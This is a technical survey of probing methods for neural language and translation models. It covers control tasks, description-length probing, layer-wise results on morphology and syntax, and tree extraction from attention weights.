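Reducing the training data indirectly discourages memorising. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures memorising directly by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which the word keeps wherever it occurs. For example, "capital" might always be labelled a preposition and "receives" an adjective. Since the labels have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's label. The paper defines selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task.

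The researchers tested ELMo, a 2018 language model with two LSTM layers above its embeddings. On the first of these layers, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, giving a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. It was slightly better than the linear probe at the real task but much better at memorising random labels. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which switches off units at random during training and was the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

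For dependency links, the probe had to find the word that each word attaches to. The control task randomly assigned each vocabulary word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on these meaningless rules (93.0%) than on real syntax (92.3%).

Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. These are the part-of-speech results for the linear probe:

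| Vectors | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM above ELMo's embeddings | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Layer 1 has higher accuracy, but layer 2 has higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can extract word identity more easily from layer 1 and use it as a shortcut to the part of speech. Layer 2's accuracy hardly differs from the untrained network's, but its selectivity is more than ten points higher.

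This does not prove that layer 2 represents parts of speech better. Control-task accuracy depends partly on the layer, because a layer that retains word identity makes it easier for the probe to memorise each word's label. This matters for translation encoders, where Voita and colleagues found that most information about word identity survives to the top layer. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objects that control tasks hardly resemble language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label, so the ideal solver only memorises. The paper proposes comparing the information in a vector before and after a function removes part of it. The choice between the two criteria may matter little in practice, because *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) found that they agree closely when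 ranking part-of-speech probes in English, French and Spanish.

Control tasks can also fail. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that uses a prompt to a language model as the probe. The method scored 74.48% on randomly assigned parts of speech, which would make it the least selective probe in the study, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Random labels show how much a probe can memorize only if the probed model contributes nothing to learning them, and a capable language model may well contribute.

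### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how hard it is for a probe to reach its accuracy. In its setup, one person has the vectors and their labels, and must send the labels in as few bits as possible to another person who has only the vectors. If both have the same probe, and it gives the correct label a probability q, sending that label takes −log₂ q bits. This is three bits when q is 1/8, one bit when q is 1/2, and almost none when q is close to 1.

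The total must also cover the probe, since the receiver does not start with a trained one. In the method called online coding, the sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both sides then train identical probes on those labels and use them to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until they reach 100%, roughly doubling the data each time. With n₁ labels in the first block, the total length is

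L = n₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ qᵢ

where the sum covers the remaining labels and qᵢ comes from the probe trained on the blocks before label i. A pattern that the probe can learn from few examples gives a short code. The alternative, variational coding, adds the cost of describing the probe's weights to the cost of the labels, and removes units that are not worth their cost.

Voita and Titov applied both methods to ELMo with probes that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The table gives the online code lengths, in thousands of bits, for real and random parts of speech.

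| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, random | Length, real | Length, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At the embeddings, the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real ones because a word's embedding and random label never change, whereas its real part of speech may depend on the sentence. The code length still distinguishes the two tasks because the random labels take far more effort to learn. With variational coding, the layer-one probe needed 55 and 35 hidden units for the real labels but 272 and 260 for the random ones.

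The researchers also replaced the weights above ELMo's embeddings with random matrices. On a larger part-of-speech dataset, layer-one accuracy was only slightly higher for the trained network (97.8%) than for the random one (95.7%), but the code lengths differed much more, at 192,000 bits for the trained network and 294,000 for the random one. The random network's two layers had almost the same code length on every task, so the differences between ELMo's two layers came from training.

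Small differences in accuracy between layers proved unreliable. On parts of speech, layers 1 and 2 scored 97.48% and 97.31% with one random seed for the probe, but 97.38% and 97.48% with another. Their code lengths differed clearly with both seeds. But description length does not always give a consistent ranking either. For names of people, places and so on, a task that concerns meaning, the evidence for an order depends on the method. Layer 1 had the shorter code with variational coding (27,000 bits against 30,000), while layer 2 had the shorter code with online coding (26,000 against 27,000) and was 0.3 points more accurate.

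### Do simple probes and layer comparisons solve the problem?

Belinkov and colleagues replied to part of this criticism. They used a linear probe on one word or word pair at a time, mainly to compare layers. They argued that a stronger classifier usually raises all the scores without changing which representation is best.

Belinkov's doctoral thesis, *On Internal Language Representations in Deep Learning* (2018), compares linear and non-linear classifiers in an appendix on speech recognition, and also reports consistent trends across classifiers more generally. In a later review, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), Belinkov describes the evidence as somewhat anecdotal and notes that selectivity can reverse a ranking.

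A linear probe memorises less than one with a large hidden layer, but its 71.2% accuracy on random labels shows that it still memorises a lot. Comparing layers controls for whatever is the same across them, such as the labels, the sentences and the type of probe, but not for differences in how easily a probe can recover word identity. In ELMo, word identity was easier to recover from the lower layer, which favours low layers on any task where knowing the word helps. This bias is therefore more likely to affect findings that low layers best represent parts of speech and word forms than findings that higher layers represent syntax better.

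When Belinkov and colleagues probed encoders for dependency labels, accuracy rose after the first layer in translation encoders but fell in untrained ones. Stacking LSTM layers therefore cannot by itself explain the rise. It could explain part of a fall in a trained encoder, since part-of-speech accuracy also fell from lower to higher layers in Zhang and Bowman's untrained encoder.

Simple probes can miss information. After Hewitt and Liang tuned their probes for selectivity, the best simple probe for dependency links reached 91.0%, while one with two hidden layers reached 92.8%, so the vectors contained some information about syntax that the simple probe could not extract. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, as Belinkov summarises it, therefore recommends using the most complex probe available to estimate how much information a vector contains. However, a powerful enough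 probe can recover anything that is computable from the input, even from the lowest layer, which has received the whole sentence in some form. Simple probes and description length instead measure how accessible the information is, which is usually more useful to know about a layer.

When a linear probe scores many points higher on one layer than on another, and an untrained network is included for comparison, the gap is reasonable evidence about where information is most accessible. A gap of a few tenths of a point is reasonable evidence only if it holds across random seeds and different amounts of probe data.

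### Recommendations from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers, mostly about language models, follow this basic procedure with tighter controls. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) uses the same examples, train-test split and initial probe weights for all 49 representations it compares. It also trains a second probe on shuffled labels at every layer, and counts a layer's score as evidence only if it is higher than the shuffled-label score for that layer.

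Shuffling is a weaker control than Hewitt and Liang's. If "capital" gets a new random label at each occurrence, the control probe has no consistent answer to memorise and will usually score near chance. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) shows how much this matters in a test with ten emotions, where chance was 10.0%. The best layer scored 63.6% and the shuffled-label probe 10.6%, but a classifier that used only word frequencies, with no language model, scored 54.6%. The best layer made 60% fewer errors than random guessing, but only 20% fewer than the word-frequency classifier.

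*Excess Separability* (2026) requires two controls: random labels, and the strongest classifier researchers can build from surface features. It also treats a failed linear probe as weak evidence that information is absent. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) warns against controls that cannot fail. If every example has the same token at the probed position, a probe on its embedding must score exactly 50% on a balanced two-way task, so the score confirms that the software works but gives no information about the model.

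Researchers still use control tasks like Hewitt and Liang's. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds one for parts of speech, and *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) found much lower accuracy on random labels in all five of its semantic tasks. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) applies control tasks to parts of speech and dependency relations, and notes that probes can memorise words that occur in both the training and test data.

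The broadest assessment is *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), which reviews 337 papers on syntax in Transformer language models but excludes encoder-decoders, and therefore classic translation networks. Of the 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported finding syntactic information, though publication bias may have inflated this figure. Probing has become less common, possibly because researchers are more aware of its limits. Among studies of models that read in both directions, the number using probes fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023. Graichen and colleagues recommend publishing complete results and combining probes with interventions on a model's internal state. Only 19% of the studies they reviewed had intervened in this way.

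## Word forms and parts of speech

A popular claim is that the low layers represent word forms and parts of speech. Probing results from LSTM encoders mostly support this, but the differences between layers are small. The results also depend on whether the network's input is split into words, word pieces or characters, and on the language it translates into.

### Putting a word back together

When byte-pair encoding splits "shooting" into "sho" and "oting", neither piece is a stem or an ending. The embedding of "oting" would be the same if it came from "footing", which is a noun, so the layers have to combine the pieces before any vector can represent "shooting" as a form of "shoot".

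An LSTM can combine the word's two pieces through its running state, and a Transformer encoder can do so through attention. A decoder-only model can combine them only at the last piece, "oting". A network that reads characters has to combine eight tokens instead of two.

Inflected languages make this harder. A Czech noun can take seven cases in both the singular and the plural, so each form appears less often than either of an English noun's two forms. In Belinkov and colleagues' translation tests, 6.5% of Czech words were missing from the training data, compared with 0.8% of English words. Even a correctly assembled word can have more than one possible label, as with the two uses of "der" in the running example.

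### How language models join pieces

Recent studies have looked for this process, called detokenization, in the early layers of language models. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) cites an early example, in which researchers found neurons that respond to "Libertarian" although the model receives it as two tokens, "Libert" and "arian".

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, identified which parts of a layer join the pieces of a split word. They artificially split 8,933 English words that Meta's Llama 2 normally reads as single tokens. In the second-to-last layer, they compared the vector at the final piece with the vector of the intact word, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. "Poor", split into "po" and "or", scored 0.91, while "error", split into "err" and "or", scored 0.48.

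They then used activation patching, which copies part of a network's internal state from one input into another to see how the result changes. "Poor" and "error" have the same final piece, so any difference at "or" must come from the first piece through attention. Copying the second layer's attention output at "or" from the successful word into the failed one closed 53% of the gap in similarity to the successful word, across 6,409 such pairs. For pairs with the same first piece, such as "folder" and "food" split after "fo", copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the feed-forward output closed 53%. So attention brings in information about the earlier piece, and the feed-forward network combines it with the last one.

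Splitting a word at a grammatical boundary does not always work better than splitting it elsewhere. When Llama 2 received "advanced" as "ad" and "vanced", its predictions for the next token nearly matched those for the intact word. When it received "advance" and "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had begun "draft" or "diet".

Longer words need a few more layers. For words in two pieces, the vector at the last piece was 80% of the way to the successful word after three of the 32 layers. For words in six pieces, this took seven layers. The middle pieces help by passing on information from the first. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that language models tend to assemble the beginning of a word before the whole word.

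Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in all twelve language models they tested. Models with rotary position encoding, which gives attention the distance between tokens, needed one to five layers, while models with a learned code for each absolute position needed five to ten. Busigin and Pinter suggest that direct access to distance lets an attention head pick out the previous piece in one step, but they have not tested this.

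Their method requires an intact token for comparison, so it does not work for the rare words and names that a tokenizer always splits. Joining matters most for these words, and inflected languages have many of them.

### How much the encoder represents

Belinkov and colleagues tested how well probes could predict grammatical labels from the vectors of translation encoders that read characters. The networks translated into English, or into German when the source was English. For comparison, they trained networks of the same type to output the labels directly, then trained the same kind of probe on those networks' vectors.

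| Task | Number of labels | Majority baseline | Translation encoder | Network trained on labels | Share of baseline errors removed by translation encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English parts of speech | 42 | 90.1 | 95.8 | 96.0 | 58% |
| German parts of speech | 54 | 88.4 | 94.0 | 95.4 | 48% |
| German morphology | 509 | 68.3 | 80.5 | 89.6 | 38% |
| Czech morphology | 1,004 | 70.4 | 85.2 | 90.5 | 50% |
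| Russian morphology | 602 | 74.8 | 87.7 | 90.5 | 51% |
| French morphology | 183 | 84.7 | 88.2 | 95.8 | 23% |

For English parts of speech, learning to translate was almost as good as learning the labels themselves. Czech accuracy is ten points lower than English, but the Czech task has 24 times as many labels, and the encoder removed a similar share of the baseline's errors. (The score of 88.3% for Czech characters in the previous section comes from a different comparison in the same article.)

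Encoders that read characters did better on morphology than encoders that read whole words, by up to 14 points, though the gain for English was 1.2 points. Encoders that read pieces of words scored in between, and pieces that follow grammar, such as "shoot" and "ing", did better than byte-pair pieces.

*What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?* (Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues, 2017) shows that reading characters instead of whole words helps most with rare and unseen words. For Arabic parts of speech, reading characters added 14.3 points overall and 37.6 points on words missing from the training data, and the advantage shrank as words became more frequent. Arabic writes the definite article as a prefix, "Al-", and marks many plurals with regular endings. A network that reads characters can recognise these in a word it has never encountered, whereas a network that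 reads whole words has to learn each form separately.

Models that represented morphology better did not always translate better. From Czech into English, the model using characters scored 29.0 BLEU (a measure of overlap with a human translation, from 0 to 100), and the model using byte-pair pieces scored 28.4. From German, the character model scored lower, at 34.9 against 35.6.

### Which layer of an LSTM is best

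The 2017 experiments used two-layer encoders. For German morphology with whole words, the probe scored 87.6% on the embeddings, 89.5% on layer 1 and 88.7% on layer 2. French and German parts of speech followed the same pattern. The one exception is Czech parts of speech with characters, where the paper's appendix gives 79.1% for layer 1 and 80.6% for layer 2. This may be a misprint, because the paper's main results give 79.1% for the same network but otherwise match the layer-2 scores.

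In their 2019 article, Belinkov and colleagues extended the comparison to encoders with up to four layers. Layer 1 was again the best for morphology, and in most cases accuracy fell gradually with each further layer. Decoders showed the same pattern.

A probe that received the vectors of all four layers together did clearly better than a probe on any single layer. Belinkov and colleagues conclude that the higher layers also hold some morphological information, especially about nouns and verbs. This is plausible, but the combined probe also took 4,000 numbers per word as input instead of 1,000, so it had more parameters to memorise words with.

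In *Evaluating Layers of Representation in Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues (2018) show most clearly how small the differences are. They trained encoders to translate from English into Arabic, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese. The table gives the average accuracy for English parts of speech.

| Encoder | Embeddings | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
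| Two layers, left to right | 87.9 | 92.7 | 92.7 | – | – |
| Three layers, left to right | 87.9 | 92.5 | 92.3 | 92.4 | – |
| Four layers, left to right | 87.9 | 92.0 | 91.7 | 91.8 | 91.9 |
| Four layers, both directions | 87.9 | 93.3 | 92.9 | 93.2 | 92.8 |

The first layer added four to five points, and later layers changed the score by half a point or less. When the target language was Spanish or French, layer 4 scored slightly higher than layer 1. The majority baseline, which gives every word its most frequent tag, scored 92.0% in this study, and the four-layer encoders that read only from left to right did no better.

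Part-of-speech probes can also score higher on the lower layer for reasons unrelated to translation, as the results for the untrained encoder and ELMo showed. The large gain from the embeddings to layer 1 is therefore much better established than the small decline above layer 1.

### Transformers and the problem of sentence length

Raganato and Tiedemann found a much steeper decline in six-layer Transformer encoders. In the English-German network, part-of-speech accuracy peaked at 93.18% in the third layer and fell to 87.83% by the sixth. Accuracy peaked within the first three layers for six of the seven target languages, and in the fifth for Russian.

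Raganato and Tiedemann's probe, however, had to produce the right number of labels as well as the right labels. They froze the encoder and trained a small decoder layer on it to write the labels for the whole sentence. If the decoder leaves out a label near the start, all the later labels can end up in the wrong place. They also measured how often the number of labels was wrong, and found that information about sentence length fades after the third layer.

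| Encoder layer | German: accuracy | German: wrong length | Russian: accuracy | Russian: wrong length | Chinese: accuracy | Chinese: wrong length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.06 | 8.2% | 89.47 | 6.0% | 90.81 | 12.2% |
| 2 | 93.12 | 4.6% | 90.67 | 10.6% | 92.60 | 7.9% |
| 3 | 93.18 | 4.5% | 91.86 | 3.9% | 91.68 | 13.3% |
| 4 | 92.31 | 8.6% | 91.46 | 6.0% | 89.52 | 19.0% |
| 5 | 90.85 | 13.7% | 91.98 | 12.0% | 86.47 | 22.1% |
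| 6 | 87.83 | 24.1% | 89.47 | 16.3% | 82.95 | 31.3% |

For German and Chinese, the two measures rise and fall together at every layer. In the Turkish network, trained on only 206,000 sentence pairs, about half of the outputs had the wrong length, and accuracy never rose above 68.5%. Some of the decline in the upper layers may therefore reflect lost information about length, with parts of speech still present in each word's vector.

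Length errors cannot be the only cause, because accuracy did not always fall as they increased in the Russian results. The fifth layer had three times as many length errors as the third but was slightly more accurate. The first and sixth layers were equally accurate, although the sixth had far more length errors. A probe that labels each word separately, as in the LSTM studies, would avoid length errors.

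The confound also affects comparisons between tasks. The test sentences averaged 21 words for parts of speech and six for semantic tags, and length errors on the semantic task did not increase with depth. This difference in sentence length could partly explain why results fall on one task and rise on the other.

### The influence of the target language

Belinkov and colleagues tested whether an encoder represents more morphology when the target language needs it. They trained networks on the same Arabic sentences with translations into English, German and Hebrew. The encoder that translated into English, which has the fewest endings, gave the best result for Arabic parts of speech (80.2%). The result was 78.9% for German and 78.1% for Hebrew, whose morphology resembles that of Arabic.

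They suggest that the English network simply translated better, with 23.8 BLEU compared with 9.5 for Hebrew. But a high BLEU score does not guarantee that a network's vectors encode parts of speech well. An autoencoder, which is trained to reproduce its input, scored 80.4 BLEU at copying Arabic sentences, but its vectors gave only 67.2% accuracy for parts of speech, because copying a word does not require information about its grammar.

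The effect of the target language mostly disappears with more data. In the 2018 study, the top layer's accuracy for English parts of speech ranged from 87.4% to 90.0% across target languages when the networks were trained on 200,000 sentence pairs. With two million pairs, four of the five target languages were within half a percentage point of each other, and the fifth, Chinese, was lower.

Bisazza and Tump (2018) argue in *The Lazy Encoder* that these experiments hide the effect by combining all of a word's features in one label. They trained separate probes for number, gender and tense on networks that translated the same 1.3 million French sentences into Italian, German or English. Translation usually preserves number but often not gender. The French "la pomme" (the apple) and the Italian "la mela" are feminine, while the German "der Apfel" is masculine and the English noun has no gender.

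They also made sure that their probes could not succeed by memorising words. When they gave a random half of the vocabulary a meaningless label, a linear probe on the embeddings identified those words with 86% accuracy. They therefore tested the probes only on words absent from the probes' training data. For all three features, probes on the embeddings then did no better than always guessing the most common class, while probes on the encoder's top layer did clearly better.

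This agrees with the large gain that Belinkov and colleagues found between the embeddings and layer 1. In "la pomme est petite", the article and the adjective both show the noun's gender, and the vector for "pomme" can incorporate that information. The result does not show which layer is best, because Bisazza and Tump compared only the embeddings and the top layer of three. Their networks also processed whole words without access to their endings, so word vectors built from characters might hold more morphology before the network adds any context.

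The target language had a large effect on one feature, gender. The probe was most accurate when the network translated into Italian, less accurate for German and least accurate for English. To test whether the similarity between French and Italian explained this, the researchers replaced every gendered Italian word with its masculine form and trained a new network. Its translations scored slightly higher (33.2 BLEU against 32.6), but gender became much harder to read from the French vectors. They concluded that an encoder learns a grammatical feature mainly to the extent that the feature carries over to the target words.

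A single network trained on all three target languages depended less on the target. Its average accuracy for gender was 77%, compared with 68% for the separate networks, although it translated slightly worse. Current systems usually cover many languages, so they may retain more features than the networks in these early studies.

### Word forms in current language models

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models in six languages. Nearly all were language models without a separate encoder and decoder. They tested separately for a word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection (past tense), which are easy to confuse when interpreting results from low layers.

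Linear probes could identify a word's inflection at every layer, with accuracy between 90% and 100% on English and about 80% to 90% on Turkish, the most difficult of the six languages. Accuracy in identifying the word's dictionary form was highest in the early layers and then fell, most strongly in Turkish, where it dropped from 95% to 25%. Part of this contrast may come from the tasks, since there are far more dictionary forms than inflections to choose from.

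Selectivity over random labels was also 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection but close to zero for the dictionary word, so the high early scores for the dictionary word probably reflect memorised word forms. In these models, then, the identity of the word is concentrated in the low layers, while its grammatical form stays accessible in every layer.

Li and Subramani could also shift a vector from one inflection to another, for example from past tense to the "-ing" form, by adding the average difference between vectors for the two forms. They measured success with their own probes, so the experiment shows how the vectors are arranged but not whether the model would write a different word.

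## Syntax

Experiments on LSTM encoders support a weaker version of the popular claim that syntax is represented in the layers above word forms. Relations between distant words are much easier to read from the higher layers, but those between nearby words can already be read well from the first layer. Attention weights in Transformer encoders are a second kind of evidence, because they sometimes link words that belong together grammatically, such as a verb and its object.

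### Labels for words and labels for sentences

Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016), in *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, trained networks to translate from English into French and German. The encoder and decoder each had two LSTM layers. The networks had no attention, so the decoder received only the encoder's final state, which had to contain everything about the source sentence that the translation needed.

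The researchers labelled 10,000 English sentences as active or passive and trained a logistic regression on 9,000 of them to predict the label from the English-French encoder's final state. This probe was 92.8% accurate on the other 1,000. Always answering "active" scores 82.8%, and a probe on an autoencoder scored 82.7%. The autoencoder copied English sentences with 89 BLEU, so its final state must usually have distinguished "Obama receives Netanyahu" from "Netanyahu is received by Obama" in some way. But copying words does not require a separate record of the voice, and the linear probe did not find one.

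Shi and colleagues then tested five labels at both layers. Three described the whole sentence: its voice, its tense, and the phrases at the top of its tree (a noun phrase and a verb phrase in the running example). The probe predicted these from the memory cells after the last word. The other two labels were a word's part of speech and the smallest phrase around it, which the probe predicted from the memory cells just after that word. Results for the word labels were better at the lower layer, while those for the sentence labels, especially tense, were better at the upper layer.

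The two groups of labels differ in whether they describe one word or the whole sentence, rather than in whether they concern word forms or syntax. The smallest phrase around a word is a syntactic label, yet the lower layer was better for it, while the upper layer was better for tense, which English mostly marks on the verb. The lack of attention may also have contributed to the difference between the layers. A decoder with attention reads the top-layer vector of every word, but this decoder never received the upper layer's state from the middle of a sentence, so training put less pressure on that layer to keep word labels readable.

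The translation encoders also spread information about parts of speech across more units than information about voice and tense. A probe limited to the ten most useful of a layer's 1,000 units predicted voice and tense nearly as well as a probe on all of them, but it did much worse than the full probe on parts of speech.

### Rebuilding the whole tree

To find out whether the final state also contains the structure of a sentence, Shi and colleagues tried to recover complete phrase-structure trees, which group words into nested phrases. As a string of brackets, the tree of the running example is:

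`(S (NP Obama) (VP receives (NP Netanyahu) (PP in (NP (NP the capital) (PP of (NP USA))))))`

S stands for sentence, NP for noun phrase, VP for verb phrase and PP for prepositional phrase. The researchers froze each encoder and trained a new decoder to write such strings. They used about 8 million sentences, and an existing parser produced the trees for nearly all of them. They did the same with two autoencoders, one of which copied sentences with scrambled word order. They also trained a whole network to parse, as an upper limit for comparison.

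They scored the trees with F1, which combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of real phrases that the decoder found. They also counted the edits needed to turn each predicted tree into the correct one.

| Encoder trained to | F1 | Trees scored for F1 (of 2,416) | F1 on 569 shared sentences | Edits per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy scrambled sentences | 46.6 | 818 | 58.7 | 34.4 |
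| Copy sentences | 59.4 | 796 | 70.9 | 31.3 |
| Translate into German | 80.3 | 974 | 85.4 | 17.1 |
| Translate into French | 79.3 | 1,093 | 86.6 | 17.8 |
| Parse | 89.6 | 2,362 | 93.8 | 11.5 |

In the first F1 column, the translation encoders score about 80 and the autoencoders 59, but these scores cover only trees with the right number of words. Fewer than half of the translation encoders' trees qualified, and the sentences differed from one encoder to the next. The comparison on 569 shared sentences is fairer, though these averaged 12.5 words, compared with 23.5 in the whole test set. The edit counts cover nearly all sentences and show similar results, with the translation encoders' trees needing little more than half as many corrections as the autoencoders' trees.

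The new decoder is far more powerful than a linear probe and does part of the parsing itself. In principle, it could reconstruct the sentence from the autoencoder's state and then parse it. The gap between the translation models and the autoencoder therefore measures how easily a decoder can learn to extract the tree, and is only weak evidence of whether the state contains the necessary information.

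For most types of error, the trees from the translation encoders had roughly twice as many wrong brackets as the trees from the parsing network. For errors that began with a wrong part of speech, the English-French encoder's trees had more than 16 times as many. In one case, the decoder labelled "beyond" as an adverb instead of a preposition, and a whole prepositional phrase disappeared from the tree.

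### Dependency labels and supertags in deeper encoders

Belinkov and colleagues used linear probes to study LSTM encoders with attention and up to four layers. Given the vectors of two linked English words, the probe predicted the dependency relation with 93.4% accuracy, compared with 67.1% for the majority baseline. For CCG supertags, its accuracy was 91.9%, compared with 72.1% for the baseline and 93.1% for a dedicated supertagger from 2015. The probes made 80% fewer errors than the baseline on dependency labels and 71% fewer on supertags.

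The appendix to their article gives supertag accuracy at each layer for networks that translate from English into four languages.

| Target language | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | All four together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 88.15 | 88.70 | 88.80 | 89.50 | 91.60 |
| Czech | 84.90 | 86.20 | 86.60 | 85.10 | 89.90 |
| French | 87.70 | 88.60 | 88.10 | 88.80 | 91.30 |
| Spanish | 87.55 | 88.10 | 88.35 | 88.90 | 91.20 |

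Layer 4 is the best single layer for three of the target languages, but the best layer is only 1.1 to 1.7 points ahead of layer 1. Scores also do not rise steadily with depth, since layer 2 does better than layer 3 for French and better than layer 4 for Czech. In Zhang and Bowman's supertag results, a gap of 0.6 points between two layers reversed when the probe had less data, so differences of this size may not hold under other conditions. Combining the layers improved scores more than moving from layer 1 to the best layer did. This suggests that different layers hold different parts of the information, although the combined probe again has more weights.

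Accuracy on dependency labels rises more clearly with depth. Layer 4 was the most accurate in every network except the one with a French encoder, where layer 3 was. Among networks trained on United Nations documents, layer 4 reached about 88% in those translating from English and about 80% in an English autoencoder. The autoencoder's accuracy also rose with depth, but the gap widened at each layer, so learning to translate produces a larger rise than learning to copy. In untrained networks, accuracy fell after the first layer, so the rise depends on training.

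Character input helped with morphology but was a disadvantage for syntax. In two-layer Czech-English networks, the encoder that read characters scored 89.3% on dependency labels, while the best encoder that read pieces of words scored 90.3%. A third layer brought the character encoder to 90.2%. In English-German networks, the extra layer closed most of the gap. An encoder that has to build words from characters first may need more layers to represent syntax equally well.

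### Near and distant words

Belinkov and colleagues also sorted the dependency results by the distance between the two words. As the distance grew, accuracy fell by up to 25 points in the low layers but by under 5 points in the higher layers. In the running example, the link between "receives" and "capital" would therefore benefit more from the higher layers than the link between "the" and "capital".

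The relations that improved most, by up to 20 to 25%, included dependent clauses (as in "Obama left after Netanyahu spoke"), items in lists, words joined by "and", and appositions. Subjects and objects improved consistently but less. Determiners and auxiliary verbs hardly improved, nor did the link between "and" and one of the words it joins.

These groups differ in how predictable their labels are, as well as in distance. A link between a determiner and a noun nearly always has the same label, so a probe can predict it from the two words alone. A noun may be the subject or the object of a verb, so the probe needs context to predict the label. Low layers may do well on short links partly because their labels are easy to predict.

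Every layer also did better than the one below it at every distance, so the low layers represent syntax less well than the higher layers even for nearby words. The difference is small for them and large for distant words.

### Phrase boundaries in a Transformer encoder

Raganato and Tiedemann's results for six-layer Transformers look different. In one task, chunking, the probe marks where short phrases such as "the capital" begin and end. Accuracy peaked between the second and fourth layers for six of the seven target languages, and in the first layer for Turkish, which had the least training data.

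Their probe had to produce the right number of labels, which made it fail more often in the upper layers, as with parts of speech. In the English-German encoder, however, chunking accuracy was 93.92% at both the third and fourth layers, although length errors rose from 3.5% to 10.1%. Accuracy then fell to 89.92% at the sixth layer. The length requirement may explain part of the decline near the top, but nothing in these results suggests that phrase boundaries are easiest to read there.

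Chunking is also a fairly local task, so it is poorly suited to detecting a rise in the upper layers for distant words, like the one in LSTM encoders.

### Does the target language change the syntax?

Bisazza and Tump found that the target language strongly affected how well an encoder represented French gender. The effect seems to be much weaker for phrase structure. Chang and Rafferty (2020), in *Encodings of Source Syntax*, trained four-layer LSTM encoders on about 11 million English sentences with translations into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, and an autoencoder on the English alone. A probe with one hidden layer then used the top layer of each encoder to predict the types of the three smallest phrases containing each word. For "USA" in the running example, the answers would be noun phrase, prepositional phrase and noun phrase, from smallest to largest.

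On all three tasks, the five translation encoders beat the majority baseline and differed from one another by less than two percentage points. They also did well and badly on the same labels, with correlations between encoders above 0.98. Translation quality varied far more, from 24.9 BLEU for Chinese to 56.3 for Spanish, although BLEU scores for different languages are not strictly comparable. The autoencoder did not consistently beat the baseline.

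These networks were trained on several times more data than those of Bisazza and Tump, and in earlier part-of-speech experiments more data reduced the influence of the target language. The two properties may also differ in how widely they are useful, since the gender of a French noun matters only for some target languages, while knowing which words form a phrase probably helps with all of them.

To find out how the encoders recognise phrases, Chang and Rafferty compared the 50 sentences with the highest accuracy and the 50 with the lowest. Infinitives with "to" occurred in 26 of the best sentences and five of the worst, and negation occurred in 13 of the best and four of the worst. Sixteen of the worst sentences, but none of the best, had an apposition or left out a form of "to be", as in "They declared the talks over". The researchers conclude that the encoders rely on explicit grammatical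 cues.

Sentence length complicates this, because the worst sentences averaged 21.7 words and the best 9.3, which gave the worst more room for difficult constructions. But length cannot explain why infinitives and negation were more common in the shorter sentences. The encoders also processed text only from left to right. In ten of the worst sentences, an embedded clause came before the words that introduce it, as in "The talks failed, said Obama". A left-to-right encoder's representation of "talks" cannot reflect the "said" that comes later.

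A grammar-based parser did 9% better than the translation encoders on the 50 sentences where the encoders did worst, although its overall accuracy was 7 to 9% lower than that of the LSTM-based models. Part of this advantage comes from choosing the sentences that way, but the result still suggests that some of the difficulty lay in the encoders rather than the sentences.

### How to extract a tree from attention weights

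Probes need labelled training data, and a powerful probe may learn the task itself. Transformers offer an alternative, because each attention head gives every pair of words a weight. If words attended to the words they depend on grammatically, a head's weights would contain the dependency tree.

To extract a tree, researchers treat each weight as a score for attaching one word to another. They then look for the tree with the highest total. It must have one root, attach every other word to exactly one word, and contain no loops. Suppose that in "Obama receives Netanyahu", a head gives "Obama" a weight of 0.4 on "receives" and 0.6 on "Netanyahu", and gives "Netanyahu" 0.3 on "receives" and 0.7 on "Obama". Choosing the largest weight for each word would attach the two names to each other and leave out the verb. With "receives" as the root, three trees are possible:

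| Attachments | Total weight |
|---|---|
| Obama to receives, Netanyahu to receives | 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 |
| Obama to receives, Netanyahu to Obama | 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1 |
| Netanyahu to receives, Obama to Netanyahu | 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 |

The algorithm picks the second tree, which attaches "Obama" correctly but "Netanyahu" incorrectly. For real sentences, the Chu-Liu-Edmonds algorithm finds the best tree without listing every possible tree.

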